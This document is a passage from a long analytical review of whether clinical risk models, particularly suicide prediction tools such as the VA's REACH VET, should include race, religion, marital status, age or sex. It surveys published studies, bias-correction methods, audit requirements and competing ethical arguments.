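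The new version of the calculator gives Black and Hispanic women higher estimates of success, which could encourage more of them to attempt a vaginal birth. That is a benefit if the old estimates were too low, but a failed attempt can end in an emergency caesarean. Changing the calculator may have little effect on what doctors do. The Digital Medicine Society reports that institutions in a New York coalition hardly used it, although race still often influenced how their clinicians advised women.

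### A cancer model that did worse without race

Removing race can also make predictions worse for minority patients. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, used the records of 4,230 patients in a Californian health system to build models with and without race and ethnicity. The false negative rate is the share of recurrences that occurred in patients the model had rated low-risk.

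| Model | False negative rate, Hispanic patients | False negative rate, White patients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without race and ethnicity | 12.0% | 3.1% |
| With race and ethnicity | 9.2% | 7.9% |

The model without race and ethnicity missed four times as large a share of recurrences among Hispanic patients as among White patients. Patients whose recurrences are missed may get fewer follow-up scans because their scores are low. Adding race and ethnicity nearly closed the gap, but mostly by making the model worse for White patients. The confidence intervals for Hispanic patients were wide and overlapped (6.0% to 18.6% without race, 3.9% to 14.9% with it), so the size of their gain is uncertain.

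### Dialysis centres without race data

Race can also affect how regulators judge healthcare providers. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people and most people with kidney failure, rates dialysis centres by comparing their patients' deaths with the number a formula predicts. The formula has included race and ethnicity. In July 2025, Medicare stopped collecting this information on the form for patients starting dialysis. Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes a simulation of the possible effects, based on 6,895 centres from 2017 to 2020.

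When race and ethnicity were removed from the formula, 27% of the centres with the highest proportions of Black patients moved to a better category, as did nearly 22% of those with the most disadvantaged patients. About 15% of centres with fewer disadvantaged patients moved to a worse one. These changes suggest that the original formula predicted fewer deaths among Black patients. A centre with 18 deaths looks worse than average if the formula predicts 16, but better than average if removing race raises the prediction to 20, even though its care hasn't changed.

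A better rating could help a centre that the old formula rated unfairly, or it could send patients to a centre where too many people die. The simulation can't show which of these would happen, and Medicare has not made clear how it will calculate future ratings.

### How much is the extra accuracy worth?

A model that leaves out race may be less accurate without doing patients much harm. Coots, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk*, propose judging models by the decisions they change. Suppose that treatment is worthwhile above a threshold t. For a patient whose true risk is r,

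gain from treatment = b × (r − t)

where b is the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have the outcome. At r = t, the benefit equals the cost, so it makes no difference whether the patient gets treatment.

Suppose patients are treated if their predicted risk is at least 7.5%. If a patient's true risk is 20% and a group-blind model predicts 15%, the error is large, but the patient is treated either way. If the true risk is 8.5% and the model predicts 7%, the patient misses out on treatment, but the expected loss is only b × 1%, where b is the benefit to a patient whom treatment helps. Treating 100 such patients would help eight or nine of them, but the downsides of treating all 100 would cancel out the benefit to seven or eight.

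One analysis examined models of cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Removing race and ethnicity made their predictions poorly calibrated within groups, yet at least 95% of patients would have received the same decision. Most of those whose decisions would have changed were close to the decision threshold, so they had little to gain or lose. The analysis assumes that models that include race and ethnicity estimate risk correctly, which would not be true if the recorded outcomes were biased.

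Coots and colleagues add that race may be worth more when a health system has to ration care. A patient who just misses a limited place may be far above the risk at which care becomes worthwhile, so that patient can lose a great deal. Someone else gets the place, however, and the overall effect of replacing a patient with risk r₂ by one with risk r₁ is

b × (r₁ − r₂)

In the invented outreach programme, using the group-aware model replaces 50,000 members of group 2 with the same number from group 1. Their risks differ by 0.03 percentage points, which accounts for the 15 additional people reached (50,000 × 0.0003).

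### What carries over to suicide

Suicide programmes usually ration care, so the reassuring result for treatment thresholds doesn't fully apply to them. REACH VET flags a fixed share of patients, so each patient added to the list displaces another, as on the transplant list. But suicide is so rare that each swap matters little on average. With the risks in the example, a programme would have to swap about 3,300 patients to reach one more person who will die by suicide.

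That also makes the effects of removal very hard to observe. In the 2018 REACH VET data, about 3.4 flagged veterans a month died by suicide within 30 days. If removing race changed that number by 10%, the difference would be about four deaths a year nationwide. A hospital could see much sooner how many patients of each race gained or lost a flag, and whether those who gained one received a safety plan or an appointment.

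Developers also can't check a suicide model the way they can check a kidney equation, because a patient's suicide risk can't be measured directly. This makes label bias in the recorded deaths much harder to detect.

The kidney and heart examples show how to remove race from a model. Developers should refit the model, because deleting a term from an old formula can leave large errors, as it did for the potential kidney donors. They should also reconsider any fixed threshold, since a new model can flag far fewer people at the same threshold. REACH VET avoids that problem by flagging a percentage of patients.

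Past mistakes are harder to correct in suicide prediction than in kidney care. A hospital can restore the transplant waiting time that a kidney patient lost because of a faulty equation. A health system could rescore living patients whom an old suicide model ranked too low and offer them care now, but it can't help those who have died.

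## What can be done besides keeping or deleting the variable?

Developers can also replace a sensitive variable with more direct measures, change the training data, or give each group its own model or threshold. In tests on suicide and depression, some of these methods greatly narrowed the gaps between groups. But most of these methods still use the variable at a different stage, and they can backfire if the recorded outcomes are wrong.

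### Measuring what the variable stands for

Suppose that 60% of unmarried patients and 5% of married patients live alone, and that living alone doubles the risk of suicide while marital status has no effect of its own. Unmarried patients will then die by suicide about 1.5 times as often as married ones (1.6/1.05), and a model that uses only marital status will give all of them higher scores. If developers add a variable for living alone and refit the model, the weight on marital status falls to about zero and they can drop it. The model then raises scores only for patients who live alone, whether or not they are married.

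Some evidence suggests this could work for marital status. *Hierarchical and nested associations of suicide with marriage, social support*, a study of older people in rural China, found that marital status became the leading factor only after the researchers removed depression, quality of life and social support. *Risk and protective factors for suicidality in older adults* reports that loneliness multiplied the odds of suicidal thoughts by 2.24, compared with 1.44 for not having a partner. For deaths, *Assessment of the relationship between living alone and suicidal behaviors* found a 27% higher hazard among people who live alone.

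Diagnostic codes rarely capture such circumstances, but clinicians often mention them in notes. In *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization*, Yang, Mitra and colleagues (2025) used software to find isolation, violence, money problems and barriers to care in clinicians' notes about veterans. Their better model had an AUC of 0.611 with clinical records alone and 0.621 with demographic variables added. Adding social factors from codes and notes, including the loss of a relative, raised it to 0.639.

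The researchers tested the social factors only alongside race and marital status, so the study shows the value of adding them, but not whether they could replace those variables. The software also didn't look for discrimination, one possible reason for racial differences. The results are inconsistent too. Yang and colleagues report that the top 10% of scores included 79% of the suicides and the top 20% included 91%, which would require an AUC of at least 0.83.

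Substitutes can also be sensitive personal information. *Target-based fusion using social determinants of health to enhance suicide prediction* combined health records with information from a survey of young people, and being non-religious was one of the survey variables that most consistently predicted risk. Combining the two sources raised sensitivity by almost 10%, which means finding at most five more suicide attempts in each validation set, since each set had about 50.

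### Rebalancing the training data

*Resampling to address inequities in predictive modeling of suicide deaths* (Reeves, Bhat and Goldman-Mellor, 2022) compares three ways of training a model, using 35 million records of emergency department visits in California. The first, which developers often use, discards most survivors' records so that half of the training records belong to people who died. The second draws 7,500 records from each of eight combinations of race and outcome, so that every racial group has equal numbers of deaths and survivors. The third fits a separate model for each racial group. The table gives sensitivity for the logistic regressions, with the false positive rate in brackets.

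| Group | Balanced by outcome only | Balanced by race and outcome | Separate models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 76% (43%) | 61% (29%) | 58% (25%) |
| Hispanic | 32% (6%) | 63% (24%) | 63% (26%) |
| Black | 30% (7%) | 52% (22%) | 56% (34%) |
| Asian | 43% (9%) | 58% (21%) | 69% (34%) |

Balancing by race narrowed the largest gap in sensitivity from 47 percentage points to 14 by removing the differences in base rates. In the original data, 161 of every 100,000 records of White patients belonged to someone who died by suicide, compared with 47 for Black patients. In the balanced data, both shares are 50%. This raises a Black patient's predicted odds about 3.4-fold (161/47) relative to a White patient's, which has much the same effect as lowering the threshold for Black patients.

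If these rates held for all the records, balancing by race would lower overall sensitivity from 66% to 61% despite the gain for minority patients, because most of the suicides were among White patients. Both versions would flag about a quarter of visits. Native American patients had the highest suicide rate but too few deaths to be included.

Because balancing inflates the predicted risks, *Predicting suicide attempts among Norwegian adolescents without using suicide-related items* recommends recalibrating the model afterwards and testing it on data with the real proportions. But recalibrating within each racial group restores the differences in base rates, and with them much of the gap in sensitivity.

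Reweighing achieves a similar balance without discarding records. Each record gets the weight

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose half of the patients are Black and half are White, and 5% of the Black patients and 15% of the White patients have a depression diagnosis. A Black patient with depression gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.10 / 0.025 = 2, and a White patient with depression gets 0.67. After weighting, the rate of depression diagnosis is 10% in both groups.

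*Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (Park, Hu and colleagues, 2021) tested removing race and reweighing in models of postpartum depression among 573,634 women insured by Medicaid, the US public programme for people with low incomes. The original model flagged Black women 31% as often as White women. Removing race raised this to 61%, and reweighing raised it to 79%. The gap in sensitivity fell from 19 percentage points to 5 after removing race and to 2 after reweighing.

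A later study, *Preparing for the bedside* (Liu, Joly and colleagues, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. It compared five corrections to a postpartum depression model that a medical centre was about to use. In the 2019 data, removing race and refitting the model lowered sensitivity only from 95% to 94%. The three versions with reweighing had sensitivities of 66% to 72% and flagged non-White women no more equally. The comparison used a fixed threshold of 30%, and the AUC hardly changed, so a lower threshold might have recovered much of the lost sensitivity.

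The medical centre removed race, partly because its reviewers doubted that clinicians would know what to do if the system listed race as a reason for a high score.

### Correcting the outcome

Reweighing pushes predictions towards equality even when the groups' true rates differ. In the Medicaid data, White women had twice the odds of a recorded depression diagnosis that Black women had, perhaps because Black women had less access to care. Wong, Saini and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders*, instead predicted the results of questionnaires that a Los Angeles hospital gives to all new mothers. By this measure, the odds were about 1.4 times as high for women from minority groups as for White women.

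Without correction, the share of women who screened positive but were missed by Wong and colleagues' models was 18 percentage points lower among minority women than among White women. Reweighing removed this difference by giving more weight to White women who screened positive. The same method had helped Black women in the Medicaid data, but here it led the models to flag fewer minority women. The questionnaire is also an imperfect outcome. Wong and colleagues cite studies in which low-income Black women reported milder symptoms than other women with equivalent diagnoses. The models' AUCs were only 0.60 to 0.64.

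Researchers can't replace a death certificate with a questionnaire, but they can re-examine deaths whose cause is uncertain. A health system could use text models like those tested in *Using Natural Language Processing to Improve Suicide Classification Requires Consideration of Race* (Rahman et al., 2022) to select deaths for expert review, then refit its risk model with the corrected outcomes. It is still unclear how much this would change patients' scores.

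### Separate models and recalibration

Fitting a separate model for each group lets every weight differ between groups, as a full set of interaction terms would. Both approaches need enough outcomes in each group. In *Early prediction of Alzheimer's disease using longitudinal electronic health records*, for example, pain was among the top predictors for White veterans, while getting lost was prominent for Black veterans.

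In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, VA researchers refitted the model to predict suicide attempts and deaths combined, first for all patients and then only for veterans involved with the courts or prisons. This group's suicide rate is several times that of other VA patients. Each version flagged about 672 veterans in the group a month.

| Model | PPV | Share of outcomes missed |
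| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to all patients | 11.7% | 55.1% |
| Fitted to court-involved patients only | 12.4% | 52.7% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The separate model correctly flagged four or five more people a month, but this may be an overestimate because the researchers tested each model on the data they had used to fit it. That tends to favour the model with less data, and the separate model had more than 50 weights, estimated from about 176 outcomes a month.

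Changing the outcome may have mattered more than separating the groups. Harris and colleagues applied the original REACH VET model, which was fitted to deaths alone, to court-involved veterans in 2018. When used to predict attempts and deaths combined, it had a PPV of 6.8% and missed 71.9% of cases. The model refitted to the combined outcome did much better even without separating the groups, although the two studies cover different years and define court involvement slightly differently.

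Recalibration needs less data because it keeps the model's weights and corrects only the scores. One common version is

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

where developers estimate a and b for each group. This can't improve the ranking within a group, but it can change how the group's members rank against everyone else. Haroz and colleagues found that both outside models they tested on American Indian patients were poorly calibrated at first. They used a more flexible method, isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the outcome rate among patients with similar scores while keeping the order. Afterwards, a statistical test detected no remaining miscalibration for suicide attempts in either model.

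### A different threshold for each group

*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024) tested a method that measures the model's sensitivity in the whole population, then lowers the threshold for any disadvantaged group until its sensitivity matches. Lowering the threshold gave the best balance of accuracy and equal sensitivity in 18 of 32 combinations of dataset, model and characteristic. Reweighing was best in 12, and deleting the variable was best in none.

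The researchers designed the threshold method themselves, and the characteristics included income and diabetes as well as ethnicity. Lower thresholds also produce more false positives. Dang and colleagues warn that good thresholds are hard to find for small groups, and that correcting for one characteristic often made the results less equal for another.

Setting thresholds by race amounts to adding a race term. Lowering the threshold from 2% to 1% for one group has exactly the same effect on who gets flagged as adding 0.70 to the log-odds of everyone in that group:

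ln(0.02/0.98) − ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ 0.70

The first version of REACH VET had a difference of that size between White and non-White patients. Such thresholds also raise the separate question of whether they are legal.

### Models built with a community

A model for a single community may not need race as a predictor, because nearly all the patients belong to the same group. *Artificial intelligence and suicide prevention* (Lejeune, Le Glaz and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Haroz and colleagues developed for a Native American community to identify people at risk in the two years after a suicide attempt. Its AUC was 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the method, compared with 0.57 using earlier attempts alone.

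The later test of outside models with the White Mountain Apache Tribe also depended on local knowledge and consent. The Tribal Council approved the study, the tribe's own surveillance system supplied the suicide records, and local physicians identified the kinds of visits at which staff could realistically address suicide risk. A model may need local testing because a predictor's importance can change between populations. Body mass index was the third most important predictor when Vanderbilt developed its model, but ranked 810th among these patients.

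At similar sensitivity, the facility's existing screening required 39 assessments for each visit followed by a suicide attempt, while the better outside model required 50. The model's advantage is that staff can lower its threshold to find more people, though at a sensitivity of 70% they would have to assess 123 visits for each one followed by an attempt. Haroz and colleagues plan to compare the outside models with one built for this population before anyone uses them in care.

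### Auditing a model that doesn't use race

A hospital that removes race from its model still needs race data to audit it. In *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, the model without race had a sensitivity of 65% for White patients, 54% for Black patients and 49% for Hispanic patients. The hospital can keep race in a separate file and link it to the scores only for those audits. After the study by Liu and colleagues, the health system's reviewers decided to put more weight on differences in performance than on whether a model contains a sensitive variable.

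The race data must also be reliable. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 60% for White patients and 30% for Black patients, but a fifth of the patients recorded as Black are White. The audit would then show a sensitivity of 36% for Black patients. Asking patients directly avoids guesses by staff, but some patients will decline to answer. Race was unknown for 11% to 26% of patients in the three datasets that Liu and colleagues used. These patients need their own row in the audit. In Dang and colleagues' study of UK Biobank participants, depression models had the lowest sensitivity for people of unknown ethnicity.

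For each group, an adequate audit records the number of people flagged and not flagged, with and without the outcome. These four counts give the sensitivity, false positive rate and PPV. The audit also checks calibration, gives confidence intervals, and records what care flagged patients received. It should count people as well as visits and use data not used to fit the model. Shortreed and colleagues point out that the AUC within a group tends to be slightly lower than the AUC for everyone. Each group's AUC should therefore be compared with those of other groups rather than with the overall AUC.

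The number of people with the outcome that an audit needs in each group is roughly

n = 1.96² × s × (1 − s) / d²

where s is the sensitivity and d is the acceptable margin of error. If sensitivity is about 50%, a margin of 10 percentage points requires 96 people and a margin of 5 points requires 384. The same numbers are enough to estimate the ratio of observed to predicted outcomes to within about 20% and 10%. PPV needs more, because only the people whom the model correctly flagged count towards its precision.

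Harris and colleagues had data on about 17 suicides among court-involved veterans over five months. They estimated that REACH VET missed 82.4% of them, with a confidence interval of 57.3% to 97.2%. At that rate of suicides, the VA would need more than two years of data for a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and more than nine years for a margin of 5. Including suicide attempts would supply the 96 outcomes needed for the 10-point margin in less than three weeks, but a model can work well for attempts and badly for deaths. For small groups, health systems would have to pool data on deaths over several years, and the model may change before they have enough.

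## Is it right to score patients by race, religion or marital status?

Doctors, economists and ethicists disagree about whether risk scores should use these traits, largely because they have different uses of a score in mind. Opponents tend to think of tools that steer care away from minority patients, while supporters tend to think of a doctor and patient who both want an accurate estimate. A suicide flag matches neither case completely, because it can lead to a friendly phone call or a compulsory admission. Most of the published argument is about race and only partly applies to religion or marital status.

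### The case for leaving race out

Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, examined more than a dozen medical tools that adjust for race. They accept that it was reasonable for developers to look for characteristics that correlated with the outcome, and race often did. But they argue that a correlation doesn't justify adjusting for race until someone has worked out what race stands for. The adjustment might be justified if the differences were genetic, but they think this is very unlikely because people differ more genetically within racial groups than between them. The differences more probably reflect the effects of racism, such as chronic stress. Adjusting for race does nothing about that cause, and it encourages doctors to see an injustice as a fixed fact about Black patients.

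Scoring by race can also direct care away from Black patients. One heart failure score adds three points for every patient who is not Black, and doctors are supposed to use it to decide who needs a cardiologist. A kidney stone score adds three points out of 13 for not being Black, although a later study found that race did not predict kidney stones. Tools for osteoporosis, breast cancer and children's urinary infections also give Black patients lower risk estimates. Each adjustment may have little effect, but the same person can be scored with many of them over a lifetime.

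Another objection is that racial categories are crude. Vyas and colleagues ask whether a calculator that subtracts points for being Black and for being Hispanic should subtract both for a Black woman from the Dominican Republic. The first version of REACH VET was even cruder. If its non-White term covered all non-White veterans, it gave American Indian veterans the same reduction as Black veterans, although American Indians have a high recorded suicide rate.

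Vyas and colleagues do not want doctors to ignore race, which they consider vital for studying inequality. They propose three questions for anyone who develops or uses a race-adjusted tool:

- Is the evidence for the adjustment robust?
- Is there a plausible causal mechanism behind the racial difference?
- Would the adjustment relieve health inequities or make them worse?

REACH VET's race term does poorly on the second question because it is unclear what being White stood for. The developers chose predictors with a penalised regression, which does not require an explanation of why each one predicts suicide. Harm from racism, the usual explanation for why race predicts other diseases, can hardly account for a lower recorded suicide rate among Black veterans. The answer to the third question depends on which inequity matters. The term steered outreach towards White veterans, who had more recorded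 suicides. That could narrow a gap in deaths, but it also made extra care easier for White veterans to get than for others.

### The case for using whatever predicts

The economist Manski (2021), in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that leaving race out harms patients of all races. Suppose a treatment does more good than harm if a patient's risk is above 5%. Two equally large groups have identical clinical records, but the risk is 8% in group 1 and 3% in group 2. A model that ignores group would estimate everyone's risk at 5.5%, so everyone would get the treatment and members of group 2 would be worse off. If the risk in group 2 were 1%, the model would estimate everyone's risk at 4.5%, so nobody would get the treatment and members of group 1 would be worse off. Only one group is harmed in each case, but with many kinds of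 patient and many decisions, both groups can be harmed.

The general result is an inequality. If w₁ and w₂ are the groups' shares of these patients, and U₁(t) and U₂(t) are the groups' average well-being under treatment t, then

max [w₁U₁(t) + w₂U₂(t)] ≤ w₁ max U₁(t) + w₂ max U₂(t)

A doctor who gives each group the treatment that suits it best can't do worse than one who has to choose a single treatment for everybody.

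Manski also answers four common objections. He argues that a predictor needn't be biological or causal, so race can be used even though it is a social category and nobody has shown that it causes the disease. Doctors already use a family history of breast cancer without knowing how much of the risk comes from shared genes or a shared environment. He also argues that race terms can't worsen inequities if doctors choose what is best for each patient. If some patients find the practice offensive, he says, they might still accept it if the health benefit were large enough. He challenges opponents to explain why other patient characteristics are acceptable and race is not.

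Briggs, quoted in *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022), concedes that the best decisions use every variable associated with the outcome, but objects that race "is not the same as every other covariate in our arsenal", because it stands for a wide range of factors, many of them social, and medicine does not apply it free of bias. Manski and colleagues think the two sides disagree partly because one wants the best care for the individual patient and the other wants to eliminate racial disparities. In their model, the best time to fight disparities is before disadvantage has made some patients sicker, through prevention, and once a patient reaches the clinic, the doctor does best by using all the information available.

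The mathematics is sound, but it depends on assumptions that often fail for suicide. One is that the risk estimates are accurate, which they are not if officials miss more suicides in one group. Another is that the doctor can give each patient the best treatment, but REACH VET has a fixed number of places. Using race might then increase the total benefit, but the patients who lose their places are not better off. A third is that the doctor acts only in the patient's interest, and a patient facing compulsory admission may disagree about what that interest is.

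Even where the assumptions hold, the benefit may be as small as it was for heart disease and cancer. In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) found "surprisingly modest" clinical gains for diabetes too.

### Judging people by group averages

The objection that nobody should be treated as the average member of their race applies in some form to every risk model, because they all work with averages. Paulus and Kent (2020), in *Predictably unequal*, point out that a person's risk can't be measured directly, as blood pressure can. A model can only find similar people and count how many of them had the outcome. They acknowledge that this resembles prejudice, since both judge a person by their group.

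Scoring patients by an earlier suicide attempt also relies on a group average, that of people who have attempted suicide. Most of them will not die by suicide, just as most White men will not. An objection based only on the use of group averages would therefore rule out all prediction.

A better version of the objection is that race may not be relevant to the individual patient. An earlier suicide attempt is part of the patient's own history, and a clinician can ask what led to it and whether the situation has changed. A race term gives the clinician nothing to ask about, because it reflects only that people of this race died more or less often, for reasons that the model doesn't contain and that may not apply to this patient. This is a reason to prefer direct measures, such as living alone or having a gun at home, but a weaker reason to reject race when nobody has recorded them.

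### When patients want accuracy and when they don't

Paulus and Kent try to settle the dispute by separating two kinds of decision. One is the non-polar decision, in which an error in either direction can hurt the patient. For example, someone deciding whether to take a statin risks a heart attack if the model underestimates their risk and needless treatment if it overestimates it. Patient and doctor both want accuracy, so Paulus and Kent support using race in these decisions if it improves the prediction and other variables don't capture the same information.

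In a polar decision, the patient benefits from a score in one direction, whether or not it is accurate. Someone waiting for an organ wants a high priority score, and someone facing involuntary commitment (Paulus and Kent's example) wants a low risk score. A more accurate model may therefore help the institution but harm the patient. Paulus and Kent argue that it would be wrong for a bank to use race to decide who gets a loan, even if race helped predict who would default. They presume that similar principles apply to rationing health care.

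They describe two ways to make polar decisions fairer. A developer can keep race and its proxies out of the model and use only well-established causal predictors. This follows anticlassification, the principle that decisions should not depend on a person's group. Or the developer can leave the inputs alone, compare the results across groups, and adjust them. This is closer to antisubordination, the principle that institutions should reduce inequality between groups. The two principles can conflict, because a hospital that isn't allowed to consider race can't use it to correct a disadvantage.

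The first approach would rule out most suicide risk models, even if their race terms were removed. Few of REACH VET's 61 predictors are established causes of suicide, and some may be proxies for race.

### The GUIDE recommendations

A panel of 14 experts built on this distinction in a 2024 consensus statement by Ladin, Cuddeback and colleagues, *Guidance for unbiased predictive information for healthcare decision-making and equity (GUIDE)*. It lists 31 premises and recommendations, each supported by at least 75% of the voting members. The panel met five times and consulted two focus groups of patients.

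The panel did not recommend removing race from every model. For non-polar decisions, it would allow race only if its effect is statistically robust, independent of other information that clinicians can obtain, and large enough to change some patients' care. For rationing, the panel thought the choice to include race should depend mainly on whether doing so reduces disparities. Its example is a programme to prevent diabetes, which Black patients develop more often than White patients with similar records. If the programme took the quarter of patients at highest predicted risk, Black patients would fill 31% of the places under a model that ignored race and 51% under one that included it.

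The first version of REACH VET predates these recommendations, but it shows what they would require of a suicide model.

| Recommendation | First version of REACH VET |
| --- | --- |
| Tell patients when a model that uses race informs their care | Clinicians told flagged veterans that they were at elevated risk; they would also have to mention race |
| Explain why race is in the model, with the possible harms and benefits | The VA published the weights, but weights are not a justification |
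| Report performance for each racial group | The VA said it had tested this but gave no results |
| Check that the recorded outcome means the same in every group | The VA would have to look for suicides certified as accidental or undetermined, by race |
| Assess how the model distributes resources across racial groups | The VA would have to compare the monthly lists with and without the race terms |
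| Use logic that people can examine | A regression with 61 weights meets this; version 2.0, which combines several models, is harder to examine |

The panel also agreed that developers should use race only where omitting it would harm people of colour. Taken together, REACH VET's race terms would probably fail that test, because they lowered non-White veterans' scores relative to White veterans'. A separate term that raised American Indian patients' scores might pass, if there were enough data to estimate it reliably.

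GUIDE is less helpful about what counts as a disparity. Extra points for White patients could reduce a disparity if the aim is to equalise suicide rates, but they increase one if the aim is equal access to care. The panel recommends open procedures with public involvement where such principles conflict. Ladin and colleagues add that their views reflect an American context and that another panel might weigh the harms differently. The panel's meetings started from Paulus and Kent's framework, and both were among the three chairs, so the panel's support for the framework is not independent confirmation.

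### A phone call or a locked ward

The harm from a suicide flag depends on what happens to the patients who are flagged. If they get a supportive call, the harm is to patients who are missed and don't get one. But being flagged may itself be harmful if it leads to a police visit, compulsory admission or the removal of firearms.

A score used to offer help can also lead to coercion. If a nurse calls to offer help and the patient mentions a suicide plan, the police may be sent to the patient's home. GUIDE recommends great caution in using a model for a decision it wasn't built for. A hospital could therefore use the score to decide whom to call but not whom to detain. A clinician considering detention would rely on an examination of the patient, although knowing that the model had flagged the patient could still influence the clinician's judgment.

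The harm of being missed depends on how well the help works. A later evaluation, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, again found no association between the programme and suicide. The hazard of suicide over 24 months was 0.92 times the hazard expected without the programme (confidence interval 0.68 to 1.24). A missed veteran is less likely to get a safety plan, but it is not known whether they also lose any protection against suicide.

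### What patients of different races receive

The evidence by race mostly concerns patients whom staff identified through screening or who were already in psychiatric care, not patients flagged by a model. It shows fairly small racial differences in some kinds of help and larger differences in coercion.

*Mental health follow-up and treatment engagement following suicide risk screening* covers the VA in the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years. Adjusted for screening results, earlier mental health care, age and sex, the follow-up measure was 7% higher for Black veterans than for White veterans in both years. It was 6% lower for Asian veterans and 5% to 6% lower for American Indian and Alaska Native veterans.

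*Reducing Firearm Access for Suicide Prevention* reports who received a voluntary online aid for deciding how to limit access to guns. All 2,739 patients had reported planning or intending suicide and had a safety plan. The aid was received by 31% of Black patients, 26% of White patients and 19% of American Indian and Alaska Native patients. The last figure is 14 of 75 patients, so the gap could be due to chance.

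Black youths were less likely than White youths to have a follow-up appointment within seven days of leaving psychiatric hospital, according to *Association of Timely Outpatient Mental Health Services for Youths After Psychiatric Hospitalization*.

The differences in coercion are more consistent. *Ethnicity and involuntary hospitalisation* cites British studies in which the odds of involuntary admission were more than twice as high for Black African and Black Caribbean patients as for White British patients. Some of these studies covered only people with psychosis. *Disparities in Mental Health Care* summarises a study by Shea and colleagues (2022) of one inpatient unit, where Black and multiracial patients were more likely than White patients to be there involuntarily, even after adjustment for other differences. According to the review *Race, Healthcare, and Health Disparities*, staff in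 US emergency departments sedate Black psychiatric patients more often than White ones and physically restrain Black and Hispanic patients more often. *Comparing Disparate Application of Physical Restraints on Patients* also cites higher rates of court-ordered holds among Black patients.

If the same pattern follows suicide flags, a flag could help one group on average and harm another. Suppose that

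value of a flag = benefit of contact − c × harm of detention

where c is the share of flagged patients whom clinicians detain. In an invented example, the contact is worth 1 unit to the average patient, and a detention does 30 units of net harm. If clinicians detain 2% of flagged patients in group 1 and 4% in group 2, a flag is worth +0.4 in group 1 and −0.2 in group 2. Changing the model to find more people in group 2 would then make that group worse off, until the hospital changed how its clinicians respond.

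Some patients may get no response because the model never flags them. *Implementation of Suicide Risk Estimation Analytics to Support Mental Health Care* describes a pilot in which a working suicide risk model newly flagged 121 of 3,350 encounters with White patients (3.6%), one of 286 with Black patients (0.3%) and seven of 74 with American Indian and Alaska Native patients (9.5%). These numbers don't show whether the model missed Black patients at risk or correctly rated them as low-risk, because that depends on what happened to them afterwards.

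### Religion

Patients often tell a hospital their religion so that staff can provide a suitable diet, arrange a chaplain's visit or follow their wishes if they die. Many would not expect the hospital to use the answer to estimate their suicide risk. Patients may also have good reason to keep their faith, or their loss of it, private from relatives or from staff who belong to the same community.

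If a model adds points for having no religion, a patient who leaves a church gets a higher risk score, whether leaving was a loss or a relief. If a high score can lead to detention, the hospital is in effect treating the patient's beliefs as evidence for confining them. This is less objectionable if a high score leads only to an offer of help, but patients' beliefs still affect who gets the offer.

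Declining to answer doesn't solve this if the model gives "unknown" a weight of its own.

The evidence for including religion is also weak. GUIDE's test for using race in non-polar decisions requires a robust effect, but the estimates for religion are inconsistent and, for smaller groups, based on very few suicides. A clinician can instead ask whether faith or a congregation is a source of support, and the patient can explain or decline to discuss it.

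### Marital status

Marital status is less private than religion, and its use in models doesn't have the same history as the use of race. The main objection is that it describes people's lives badly. A man whose wife left last week is still married in the records. A woman whose partner of 20 years has just died may be recorded as never married, and someone widowed last month is in the same category as someone widowed 30 years ago. REACH VET counted cohabiting patients with married ones, which makes the category more accurate in the first years of a relationship but not after estrangement or bereavement.

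Because marital status changes, an old entry can be worse than none. A patient may most need help just after a separation or a partner's death, which is also when the record is most likely to be out of date. A model could use the date of the change, but most health systems would first have to start recording it.

"Never married" can also carry some information about sexual orientation, which is more sensitive than marital status. Several veterans' models used data collected in the early 2010s, when same-sex couples could not marry in most US states. The category therefore included some people in long, stable same-sex relationships.

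Developers do not always use marital status when it predicts the outcome. Vyas and colleagues point out that marital status and insurance type both correlated with success in the research behind the old calculator for vaginal birth after caesarean. The calculator used race but left out both. The data alone can't have required that choice, so the developers had to judge which predictors were appropriate, whether or not they saw this as an ethical judgment.

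### Why age and sex attract less objection

Manski's challenge is hardest to answer for age and sex. Nobody chooses them, people are grouped by them, and institutions have used both to treat people unfairly, yet nearly every medical model includes them.

One defence of scoring patients by age or sex is biological. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* argues that ignoring age would be irrational in medicine, and that where men and women differ biologically, it makes little sense to imagine changing a patient's sex while holding everything else constant. This argument works well for heart disease or dementia but less well for suicide, because men's higher suicide rate probably owes much to social factors, such as the methods they use and their reluctance to seek help. Anyone who rejects race because its effect is social should have similar doubts about including sex in a suicide model.

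Scoring patients by age is easier to defend than scoring them by race, because most people pass through every age group. Someone who loses points at 30 may gain them at 70, so people can receive roughly equal treatment over a whole life. A person whose race lowers their score usually stays at that disadvantage.

Hospitals also record age and sex more reliably than race, and both sexes have enough suicides for developers to estimate and audit the effects. Medicine has a long history of false claims about racial biology, which gives patients a particular reason to distrust a model that uses race.

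These differences justify more caution about race, but the use of sex also needs scrutiny. The 2024 dispute over REACH VET was about points for being male and the absence of predictors that matter to women. A consistent policy would require the same checks for every such variable: what it stands for, whether a better measure exists, and who is worse off when it is used. Age would usually pass, while the result for sex would depend on whether the model also identifies women at risk.

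### What patients and clinicians accept

Most patients in the available studies accept suicide models in general. *Patient expectations of and experiences with a suicide risk identification algorithm* (Yarborough, Stumbo and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 62 people in three US health systems, of whom 42 reacted positively, 12 were ambivalent and 8 were opposed. Many saw no difference between using psychiatric diagnoses to predict suicide and using smoking to predict cancer.

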